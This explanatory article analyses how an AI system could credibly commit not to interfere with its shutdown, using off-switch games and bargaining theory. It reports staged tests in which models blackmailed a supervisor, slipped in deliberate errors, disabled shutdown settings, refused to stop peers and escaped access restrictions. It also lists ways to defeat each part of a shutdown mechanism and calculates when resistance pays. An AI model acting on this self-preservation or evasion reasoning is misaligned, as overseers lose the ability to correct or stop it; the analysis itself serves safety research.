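# Credible commitments not to interfere with a shutdown mechanism between parties of unequal power

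## What is promised, by whom and to whom

In a credible commitment not to interfere with a shutdown mechanism, a party that someone else can switch off gives the other side good reason to expect that it will leave the switch alone. The usual example is an AI system. Suppose a company lets one run its overnight software jobs, and the access rights that come with the work also let it edit the script that would turn it off. The system tells its operators that it will never do so. This may be true, but a system that would edit the script on the one night when it mattered would say the same thing, so the statement alone gives the operators no evidence either way. They would need something that a system with the opposite intention could not provide as easily, such as a view of how it reaches its decisions, or a loss it would suffer if it broke its word.

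Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have studied how parties can bind themselves when no court can enforce their promises. AI researchers came to this question later, through what they call the shutdown problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, traces that problem to Nate Soares and colleagues, who in 2015 asked for "corrigible" agents. Such agents tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not manipulate or deceive the programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and keep themselves correctable by the programmers even as they change. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a narrower version, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Both versions specify how an agent should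 behave, but not how an operator can know that it meets the specification.

### The parts of a shutdown mechanism

A factory can have one big switch that stops all the machines. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI as calling such a switch for AI "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred to describe an ecosystem of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. Any shutdown mechanism needs information that prompts someone to consider stopping the system, authority to decide, a channel that carries the order and a device that executes it. The holder is the party entitled to use the mechanism, and the subject is the party it can stop.

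OpenAI's *Control Room*, an announcement of November 2026, describes a working example from the company's research infrastructure, and Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, sets out the sequence. Monitoring software looks for signs of trouble, and either the software or a researcher decides that a job must stop. A termination request with the job's identification number then goes to a central service. The inference engine, which runs the model and returns its output, checks with that service whether the job may continue. Once the service has recorded the job as terminated, the model produces nothing more for it, though a caching layer can delay this by up to 35 seconds. If the central service fails, the engine refuses every job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* cautions that the 35 seconds begin only when someone has given the instruction, and that OpenAI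 has disclosed neither independent test results nor a count of how often it has stopped a job this way. The figure therefore rests on the company's own word, and it excludes the time taken to notice a problem and decide to stop the job.

Interference is any act by the subject meant to make the shutdown mechanism less likely to work, or its holder less likely to use it. Openly giving honest reasons against using it does not count. Interference can affect any of the four parts.

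A subject can attack the information by hiding or spoiling evidence. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) describes experiments on eight frontier models in which models slipped deliberate errors into their responses to protect themselves or another model. A subject can attack the authority by pressuring the person who decides. In a 2025 test described by Thorstad, Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A subject can attack the channel by blocking the order. In an arrangement like OpenAI's, a hypothetical agent would escape the order if it got its requests filed under another job's number. Finally, a subject can attack the device itself, as some of the models Potter and colleagues tested did when they changed system settings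 so that the shutdown process no longer worked.

These scenarios are staged. Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that the evidence so far gives little reason to expect resistance where a system's actions would lead to catastrophe. The scenarios do show that current models can perform each kind of act, apart from the hypothetical one.

When a shutdown involves more than one company, the roles are split among them. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that whoever has technical control of an intervention, whether at a chip, a data centre or a network connection, may not be the developer of the system causing the trouble. Before anyone can give an order, someone has to work out where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach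 them. A subject that wanted to delay its own shutdown could do so considerably at this stage just by keeping its location unclear.

### Hard cases

A system that openly objects to its shutdown, for reasons it has grounds to think true, does not interfere, even if it persuades the holder to leave it running. Thornley's condition, read literally, would forbid this, since the agent is trying to prevent the button from being pressed. The looser rule is more practical because part of what the holder knows comes from the system, and a holder who rules out objections also loses the correct ones, such as "the hospital's records are still being copied". Thorstad loosens the other half of the condition on similar grounds, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe ought to be free to encourage its own shutdown.

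The exemption covers only reasons, meaning facts about whether the shutdown is wise. In the blackmail test, the affair was real within the fiction, and the threat need not have contained any false statements. It was still interference, because the model threatened the supervisor with a harm that it would itself cause. Selective truth is harder to classify. A system much more persuasive than its holder could win the argument with well-chosen true statements, and no definition will settle whether that counts as honest. A second source of information protects the holder in that case.

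A system can also become too useful to stop. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that the incentives do not favour using a kill switch even where one is trivial to build, because shutting a system down carries competitive and operational costs. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software vendor's executive, argues similarly that a large firm runs thousands of connected models and agents, and stopping them all to deal with one would halt the business. A system interferes if it deletes the manual fallback so that nobody can do without it, but not if it becomes useful by doing its job well, even though that also makes the holder less likely to stop it. The two can look alike from outside for years, so a holder who wants to remain able to stop the system has to keep the fallback working, whatever the system's purposes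 are.

Protecting another system is the case with the most evidence. Potter and colleagues told each model about its past interactions with a peer but never told it to protect anyone, and rates of protective behaviour reached 99 per cent where the peer had been cooperative. Some of this behaviour was open. Duke University's *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026) quotes a model that declined to shut down its peer with the words "I will not be the one to execute that command." The article also reports the researchers' caution against interpreting this as friendship, since models may have absorbed human habits of loyalty from their training data or extended a rule against causing harm to cover deleting a partner. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, reproduced the core findings on five of the models. It found no significant difference between protecting an AI agent from shutdown and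 protecting a human employee from dismissal, which supports that caution.

An open refusal of this kind interferes with the shutdown, because the refusing model was supposed to carry it out. It is still much easier for the holder to deal with than a quietly altered setting, because the holder knows at once that the order has failed and can give it to someone else. Any commitment therefore has to cover every shutdown mechanism that the holder is entitled to use, since a promise about only the system's own switch would not cover any of this behaviour. A holder who uses AI systems to monitor or stop other AI systems needs the commitment from the monitors too.

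### Commitments, and how giving up options can help

A commitment is a step taken now that changes what a party can do, or will want to do, later. It is credible when the other side has good reason to expect the party to keep it even when breaking it would serve that party better. A system that leaves its off-switch alone when it has no reason to interfere gives little evidence that its commitment is credible.

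By this standard, the statement in the opening example was only a promise, because the system had the same options and inclinations a minute after making it as it had before. A threat to do harm has the same weakness as a promise of benefit, and *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) accordingly defines credible commitment as the ability to make both credible promises and credible threats. A prediction is different from a commitment because it binds nobody. If a system never touches its script in ten thousand trials, the operators may correctly predict good behaviour even though nobody has taken a step to secure it. Corrigibility is a disposition, or standing tendency. Training it into a system is a step, though the developer takes that step and the system is changed by it. A system that never had access to the script cannot interfere with it, but it has made no commitment,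 unlike a system that had access and verifiably gave it up.

A party can also be believed without binding itself. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining between future AI systems, uses "commitment mechanism" for a visible way of binding oneself and "commitment ability" for the broader ability to give others the same picture of one's future conduct that one has oneself. An agent whose intentions others could read would have commitment ability without needing a commitment mechanism.

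The classic explanation of why anyone would limit their own options comes from Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, a house might be worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because both know he would gain at any price below $20,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse, and a seller who still prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it.

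The buyer's bet works only if it is irrevocable and the seller can see it. Schelling noticed another weakness. Anyone due to receive a forfeit can also waive it, so the seller can find the third party and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer.

The buyer wanted a larger share of the gains from a sale that both sides already wanted, whereas a subject that binds itself not to interfere wants there to be a deal at all, since operators who cannot trust a system will give it narrower access or not run it. Older practices are closer to the subject's case. In his 1993 reminiscence *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that ancient enemies exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass and married their sons and daughters to each other.

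The ability to commit can also do harm. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do so, they crash. Clifton worries that AI agents, or the people directing them, may rush to commit to threats in the same way. A system that could bind itself to leave its off switch alone might also be able to bind itself to retaliate against anyone who uses the switch.

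### Four kinds of unequal power

How much a commitment has to accomplish depends on which party is stronger, and a party can be stronger in at least four ways. The first is being better able to stop the other from getting its way by force. The second is being better able to hurt the other. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, kept these two apart because opposing strengths can cancel each other, whereas one side's power to hurt typically does not shrink when the other can hurt it back. The third is having more to fall back on without the other party, and the fourth is knowing more.

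The balance of power between humans and AI systems currently differs across the four. Where people control the servers, they win any contest of force. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff means "you literally unplug a cable", but he called a global cutoff almost impossible, so people's advantage depends on knowing where the system runs. The two sides are closer in the harm each can do to the other. People can delete or retrain a system, but CIOL reports that in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation got around the restrictions on their internet access and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. An AI system has nothing without people to supply chips and electricity, unless it has copied itself elsewhere, whereas people without the system still have what they had before it, except for anything they have since given up. That gap narrows as firms come to depend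 on AI, and a commitment made under one balance of power may not last when the balance changes.

Developers can inspect every number inside a model and still be unable to tell what it will do. The kind of information that is hidden also matters. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) surveys models in which two parties divide a resource or fight over it. If both know the balance of power and neither can gain by striking first, a mediator can propose a division that each prefers to war, even when each is unsure how much the other minds fighting. If military capabilities are hidden, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because a strong party must receive more, which gives a weak party reason to pretend to be strong. If this carries over to shutdown, a system that conceals what it could do about its off-switch is a worse partner than one that conceals how much it would prefer to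 keep running.

### Who the parties are

The two parties are mainly humans and AI systems, but others can fill the same roles. An AI developer is the holder in relation to its own models and may be the subject in relation to a government. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that was in committee in the United States Congress when Hall wrote in September 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Feldgoise and colleagues note that some proposals would also let officials order developers to take these steps. The government has the courts and the police behind it, though the developer has most of the knowledge.

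Another pair is a strong state and a weak one, where the shutdown mechanism would stop one state's data centres. Britain, as the weaker party, has already faced this difficulty. TechRadar reports that its government rejected a proposed kill-switch power, arguing that blocking access to models at home would not stop others from building or misusing them abroad. A holder in that position needs the other state's cooperation to have a switch at all. In each pair, the holder also has something to promise, because a subject that gives up its means of resisting is exposed to whatever use the holder makes of the switch.

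There are five main proposals for making the subject's commitment hold. The subject can stake something of value that it forfeits if it interferes. Someone can take away its ability to reach the shutdown mechanism. The subject can make its decision rule readable to the holder, who can then see in advance what it will do. Developers can train an AI system to have preferences that give it no reason to interfere. An outside body, such as a court or an international inspectorate, can also check on the parties and penalise a breach.

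## When a party gains by interfering with its own shutdown

A holder needs a commitment from the subject only if the subject would gain by interfering with its off-switch. If the subject does better by leaving the switch alone, it will do so without a commitment. Whether it would gain by interfering depends on what it wants and on what it expects the holder to do with the switch.

An AI system can have a reason to resist shutdown without fearing death. A machine cannot finish any task once someone has switched it off or, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when a machine would still have reason to keep its off switch working.

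### The Off-Switch Game

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action that would be worth some amount, U, to the human. She knows U, though she cannot simply write her preferences into the robot. The robot has only a set of guesses about U, with a probability for each.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human (by disabling the switch, for example), for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it, for a payoff of U, or switch the robot off, for a payoff of 0. The robot values each outcome exactly as the human does.

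A rational human lets the act go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so a robot that waits gets the good outcomes without the bad ones. If it acts at once it gets both, and if it switches itself off it gets neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is always at least as good as the other two options, and strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. They compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers a rational decision-maker's expected utility, because the human's decision about the switch gives the robot information about U.

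Suppose a robot is considering an act that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot first waits for a human who never makes mistakes, the human will allow the act if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch working, even if it has not promised to do so.

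The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on the value of the act. If a coin toss decided whether the robot was switched off, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better by disabling the switch. A robot that regards its overseer as a random hazard has the same reason to disable the switch as a robot that does not care about her.

### A holder who makes mistakes

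Real overseers make mistakes, but they don't choose at random. Suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. The good act then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. When e exceeds 0.4, this is less than the 2 that the robot gets by acting at once, so the robot does better by bypassing the human.

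The threshold of 0.4 equals the probability that the act is bad, which is the robot's chance of being wrong if it goes ahead. Whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot is inclined to act, it does better to bypass the human if she errs more often than it would. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the act is good can tolerate an error rate of only 1 per cent in its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain that it knows the human's preferences exactly will wait only for a perfectly rational human.

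"The Off-Switch Game" argues that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off-switch, because the car's task is clear and the child cannot judge how well the car is doing it. But a system that rated its adult operators' judgment as poorly as the toddler's would conclude, by the same reasoning, that it should not show them the switch either. Even if the system had good intentions, its operators could not tell from those alone whether it had rated them correctly.

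In their fuller treatment the human errs mostly when little is at stake, and the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from waiting is then

σ²S − |μ|P

where S is how steeply, on average, the human's probability of letting the act go ahead rises with its value, and P is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it recovers because her decisions follow the value of the act. A more uncertain robot (larger σ²) has more reason to wait, and a more discerning human (larger S) gives it more reason.

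In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the convenient assumptions of normal distributions and this particular pattern of error. They found that, for any belief and any pattern of error, the robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the act is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and how often the human decides correctly in each case. The value of waiting is the expected value of the good acts she allows minus the expected harm of the bad acts she allows.

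A helpful robot that is inclined to act has a motive to evade a human who stops too many good acts, but not one who only lets bad acts through. In the running example, suppose the human stops every bad act but also stops a share x of the good ones. Waiting for her decision is worth 6(1 − x), which falls below the 2 the robot gets by bypassing her once x exceeds two-thirds. If she instead never stops a good act but lets through a share y of the bad ones, waiting is worth 6 − 4y, which never falls below 2 because the worst she can do is let the robot act as it would have done anyway.

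Wängberg and colleagues represent a human who errs as one who sometimes wants the exact opposite of what she really wants, so that the game stays between rational players. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive. With only two options the arithmetic is the same, because any mistake is a choice of the worse option. Their more substantial objection is that the robot in the earlier analysis never learns what the human likes. In their version, the human first sends the robot a message made up of her own choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from these choices, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep to the old one or leave the decision to her. Her choices become unreliable when two options seem nearly equal to her.

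Benavoli and colleagues find that if the human can err, the robot will leave the decision to her only if it is uncertain about her tastes, and even then it may not. They ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. They count every failure to defer as disabling the off-switch. This is a strong reading, since a robot that cooks without asking has not necessarily disabled its switch, but it is reasonable for acts that nobody can undo.

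Consulting the human may also reduce the robot's payoff. In the running example, a robot that loses more than 4 on each referral does better to act alone, even if the human never makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues show that if consultation reduces the payoff at all, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never defers. An AI system that makes thousands of decisions overnight, with one engineer on call, is in roughly this position. Each consultation takes up the engineer's time, so the system will act alone whenever it is confident.

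### When the AI knows something the human does not

In the games discussed so far, the human knows the value of the act and can fail only through poor judgement. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information that the other lacks. The AI still sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even though the human is perfectly rational and both sides want exactly the same thing.

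One of their examples is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has obtained code to do it. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to be of a legacy or a modern type, and only the AI knows which. Running it has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it gives 0:

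| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, a human with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 and −5, so she refuses. With version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 and +5, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she still refuses on version 1.0, where modern code would crash the computer, and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 1.75, and no other plan does as well.

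The whole improvement comes from the one case in four where the code is legacy and the computer runs version 1.0. In that case the human would have refused something worth 3, because she could not rule out the crash. A rule that the AI must always ask would prevent this evasion, but it would lower the payoff by 0.75 per round on average. A human who doubted that the AI shared her goals might well accept that loss, but within the game she has no such doubt, so she would gain nothing from the rule.

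Garber and colleagues also found that the problem disappears if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, because some best plan then has the AI always wait for her. If the AI instead knows everything that the human knows, some best plan has it never wait. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI wait less often. In a variant with three software versions, if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the AI runs one type of code without asking and asks her only about the other, for an average of 4/3. Her extra information raises the payoff only if she can tell which type of code she is dealing with, and she can tell only if the AI asks about one type and not the other.

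The obvious remedy is for the AI to tell the human what it has seen. In the File Deletion Game, if the AI reports the type of code, the human can allow the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones. The average payoff is then 2, and the AI has no reason to act alone. More generally, the AI has no reason to act alone if it can report everything it observes.

Letting an AI send the human some information, but not a full report, can make it defer to her less often. Garber and colleagues describe an AI that faces one of three situations. Two are rare and dangerous to misjudge, and the third is common and mostly harmless. If the AI can send no information, its best plan is always to wait for the human's decision, for an average payoff of 7.5. If it can choose between two messages, it can reach 9.75 by telling her which of the rare situations has arisen and acting alone in the common one.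 It might then consult her in only 2 per cent of cases. On the published figures, it can also reach 9.75 by always waiting and using one message for two of the situations, but a slight increase in one payoff would make acting alone in the common situation the better plan. With three messages, it can report every situation and go back to always waiting.

Communication makes up for missing information in these games because sending reports doesn't lower either side's payoff and neither side has a reason to lie. A system with other aims could use the same channel to mislead. Even a helpful AI can have a motive to withhold information from its overseer. Garber and colleagues considered a human who does not consider why the AI is consulting her. Giving her more information can lower the payoff for both, so even an AI with exactly her goals could gain by limiting what she sees. That would interfere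 with the information on which a shutdown depends.

### A subject with goals of its own

When the robots in these games interfere, they do so for the human's benefit. In the preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) instead considers a system that cares only about its own reward and can take permanent control of its off-switch.

The system earns 1 unit of reward for each time step it runs, and it discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. As long as it complies, there is a 1 per cent chance in each step that the humans shut it down permanently. Each step of delay therefore multiplies a reward's expected value by 0.99 for the discount and by 0.99 again for the risk of shutdown, or 0.9801 in total. The expected rewards over all steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.9801), so compliance is worth about 50.25 units.

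If the system resists, it pays a one-off cost C, earns nothing in that step and is safe from then on. The rewards from the next step onwards add up to 0.99/0.01 = 99, and resistance is worth 99 − C. Resistance pays if C is below about 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. For a discount factor γ and a shutdown risk p, the general threshold is

γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Less patient systems gain less from resisting shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a shutdown risk of 10 per cent, the threshold falls to about 3.7. If both are 0.5, the system would not resist even if that meant giving up only one step of reward, because it gives too little weight to future reward.

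The threshold also depends on how likely the holder is to shut the system down. For the patient system, raising the shutdown risk from 1 per cent per step to 10 raises the threshold from 48.75 to about 89.8, while lowering the risk to 0.1 per cent reduces it to about 8. Below roughly 0.01 per cent, the system loses more by spending a step on resisting than it gains in safety. In this calculation, then, a selfish system has reason to resist only if the risk of shutdown is high enough, given how patient the system is.

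Saklakov assumes that resistance always succeeds, and much depends on this. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q and that failure leaves the system with nothing. The expected payoff from resisting is then 99q, which exceeds the 50.25 from complying only if q is above about 51 per cent. If attempting resistance also lowers the payoff by 20, whether or not it succeeds, q must be above about 71 per cent. In either case, an entirely selfish system with a one-in-three chance of success would do better to comply.

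He models an aligned system, one whose goals match human interests, by making C enormous, because seizing control would violate the system's values. His theorem that an aligned system never fights follows from that definition and does not help anyone find out whether a given system has such values.

### Trusting or striking first

Saklakov's second game lets the humans respond. They choose between trusting the system and shutting it down pre-emptively, while the system chooses between cooperating and fighting. If the system would gain by fighting humans who trust it, the humans can foresee this and shut it down first. He concludes that stable peace is impossible unless the system would lose by fighting.

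The argument is informal, and most of its payoffs are given as words such as "high" and "very low". It fails when the system would neither gain nor lose by fighting, because neither side can then do better by abandoning peace, so peace is an equilibrium. In all other cases the argument is sound, provided each side knows the other's incentives.

A commitment not to interfere benefits the party subject to shutdown most when that party would otherwise gain by interfering. Suppose resistance reduces the system's payoff by 10, so that it gets 89 by fighting humans who trust it and 50.25 by complying. Humans who can do this calculation will shut the system down at the start, and it will get nothing. If it could give up the option of fighting and show them that it had, it would get 50.25, and the humans would keep whatever it produces for them.

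Peace is possible when a system would lose by fighting, but Saklakov points out that humans who merely suspect the system may still strike first and shut it down. A system that expects this faces a higher shutdown risk, which, as the figures above show, makes resistance more attractive. Humans' suspicion can therefore create the hostility they feared. The game also has no stage at which the two sides could talk or bargain before choosing.

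### When the holder can do without a commitment

Taken together, the games suggest that a subject needs no binding commitment if it shares the holder's goals but is unsure of the details, and if the holder is competent, well informed and easy to consult. Any of these conditions can fail.

Shared goals are the hardest to establish. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoff in such a game may only be the best available approximation of what a person wants. An AI that evades shutdown to maximise that payoff could then be acting in a way the person would object to. Both players in these games also know the payoffs, whereas the operator of a real system does not, and even a system with aims of its own could describe itself as humble and uncertain.

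A robot's uncertainty about what a human wants can fade as it learns more. In the Off-Switch Game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and only then decide whether to go ahead. They also found that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches its evidence, so a designer can't solve the problem simply by adding uncertainty. Extra uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, and a company selling such robots would be under pressure to make them more confident.

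The holder's competence matters only relative to the subject's. An engineer who is wrong in 5 per cent of cases is a good overseer for a system that is wrong in 20 per cent, but a poor one for a system that is wrong in 1 per cent. Better tools for inspecting the system's work can reduce some of the engineer's disadvantage, and so can full reports from the system, if the engineer has time to read them and reason to believe them.

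If the subject is selfish, the holder can do without a commitment only as long as the subject would lose a lot by resisting, would be unlikely to succeed, or hardly values the future it would gain. Developers can also try to remove the gain by training a system to be indifferent to shutdown. Otherwise the holder is relying on circumstances that can change without anyone deciding to change them. Saklakov's system either resists at once or never does, but he notes that this would no longer follow if waiting made success more likely or reduced what the system would lose by resisting. A system with a 30 per cent chance of success this year and a 60 per cent chance next year would comply this year and resist the next, and during the first year it would behave just like a system that never meant to resist.

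## Why a promise weakens as its maker grows stronger

A subject that grows more powerful may openly resist shutdown, but even if it never touches the off-switch, it can insist on better terms in later dealings with the holder. A holder that expects this may shut the subject down while still able to, although both sides would have preferred a promise that the holder could rely on. Political scientists call this kind of failure a commitment problem.

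Suppose a company lets an AI system use some computing time for its own projects, and in exchange the system leaves its off-switch alone. The company can stop development and keep the current version on these terms, which are worth 5 to each side. Or it can develop a far more capable version, and the two sides will then have 20 to divide, but the system could secure 18 of that for itself whatever the company did.

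| | Company | System |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 5 | 5 |
| Continue without a binding promise | 2 | 18 |
| Continue with a binding promise of 8 | 8 | 12 |

The company stops, and the two sides lose 10 between them. Any binding promise that gave the company between 5 and 15 would have avoided the loss. The present system may sincerely offer the company 8, but this doesn't change the outcome, because the later system will be able and willing to take 18.

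The argument has four premises, and if any one of them is false, the company has no reason to stop, or no way to. The first is that each side's share depends on what it would get if the agreement broke down. If the two sides instead halved whatever they produced, the company would expect 10 and continue. The second is that the subject's position will improve. If the later system could secure no more than 15, the company would get at least 5 and would continue. The third is that nothing available now will bind the subject later. If a court could enforce the promise of 8, the company would accept it. The fourth is that the holder can still stop today. If the company could no longer stop, it would have to take the 2.

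### The rising state

The argument comes from Fearon (1995), who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided. In one of his models, two states share a territory over many periods. In each period, one state demands a share, and its rival either accepts or goes to war, which settles the division for good. The first state's chance of winning is about to rise. Once it has risen, that state will demand as much as its rival will accept. Before then, the most it can concede is to demand nothing for one period. If the rival's coming decline is large enough compared with its costs of fighting, that concession does not make up for the poor terms afterwards, and the rival attacks at once.

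Both states in this model know the odds and what the other wants, so neither better information nor a sincere declaration would prevent the war. Fearon argues that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. In his example, the war over Kuwait, Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but that conquest would have given it great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. For the same reason, a company might shut down a system that it is sure will never attack anyone.

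The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, it would lose no bargaining power and would not need to fight now. Similarly, a holder would keep its bargaining power and would not need to use the switch now if it could bind itself to use a still-working switch whenever the terms fell below a fixed level. Without that commitment, the subject can expect the holder to give in, because a system that pays the holder 2 is better for the holder than one it has switched off.

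People often keep promises because they want others to trust them again, but this motive is weak if a single breach ends the relationship. Fearon describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot, even if they would otherwise be neighbours for years, because the victim could not retaliate. Similarly, if a holder deletes a system, or a system permanently disables its off-switch, the other side has no later chance to respond.

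### How large a shift it takes

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition under which bargaining must break down. Two sides divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. Both value a benefit that is one period away at γ times its present value, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − γ). At time t, the rising side could use force to secure a total of M₁(t) for itself, and the declining side could secure M₂(t), though using force destroys some of the benefits. A costly breakdown is certain if

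γM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left-hand side is the power shift, or how much the rising side's position improves in one period. The right-hand side is the surplus from agreement, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by force. For the company, stopping is the equivalent of using force. If we ignore discounting and anything earned before the new version arrives, the system's position improves from 5 to 18, a shift of 13. The surplus is 20 − (5 + 5) = 10, which is less than the shift, so the company stops.

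For a war, the condition becomes simpler. Suppose that fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefits and that the rising side's chance of winning goes up by Δ. If both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, war follows when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, the declining side attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If fighting destroys a third, the fall must exceed 50 points, and if it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough. A firm that cannot do without its AI system is therefore less likely to shut it down early and more likely to accept whatever terms the system later sets.

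Powell shows that the same condition applies when neither side is growing stronger. Suppose a side's chance of winning is 2f higher if it attacks first than if the other side does. If it chooses to talk, it gives the other side the opportunity to attack first and so lowers its own chance of winning by 2f. War follows if 2f(1 − d) > d, the same threshold as before. A system that could disable its off-switch in seconds, but only if it acted before its operators noticed, might create a commitment problem even if it never became more capable.

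Bargaining can also break down when the thing in dispute is a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. Baliga and Sjöström call a similar difficulty Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid off Danish invaders and made them a bigger threat. An operator who keeps an AI system cooperative by granting it more computing power could fall into the same trap.

Powell reports a 1996 proof by Fearon that concessions that shift power need not lead to war, as long as small concessions produce only small shifts. The side that is gaining power can then ask for a little at a time, and its rival never does better by fighting. Bargaining can fail if one concession, such as territory that includes a mountain pass, causes a jump in power. Where fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefits, Powell finds that the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. An operator could apply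 this by widening a system's access rights in small steps. That would make a sudden crisis less likely, but it would not stop the operator from losing power, since the gaining side in Fearon's proof always demands the most its rival will tolerate.

Powell also describes a reason to fight that does not depend on a power shift. Deterring an enemy for ever can cost more than a war that removes the threat. Similarly, if a holder must pay for constant monitoring to rely on a subject's promise, it may decide that shutting the subject down is cheaper.

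### Humans and AI systems as the two sides

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies these ideas to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan around what others will do, and are about as powerful as humanity. He excludes far stronger systems because bargaining models do not apply when one side is as much more powerful than the other as people are than ants.

He gives three reasons to expect a power shift. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire abilities suddenly, and they may come to improve their own successors. He considers sudden jumps especially dangerous because Fearon's proof of peaceful bargaining covers only continuous change. His evidence for such jumps is a set of benchmark results from 2022. Yet he argues that there is no obvious way to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a conflict,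 so a jump in scores is weak evidence of a jump in power. Power could also jump without a jump in scores. A system's scores might rise steadily through the month in which it first became able to copy itself to servers its operators do not control.

Goldstein treats an agreement about an off-switch as a power shift, this time in the humans' favour. A system that accepts the switch is weaker from then on and has to consider what the holder will demand next. He expects compromise to be unusually difficult here, as it would be over a system's right to improve itself, where even limited permission would bring a limited power shift. But Fearon's 1996 proof allows two sides to bargain over limited shifts. A system might accept a switch that pauses it before it accepts one that deletes it, or accept a switch at some data centres before others.

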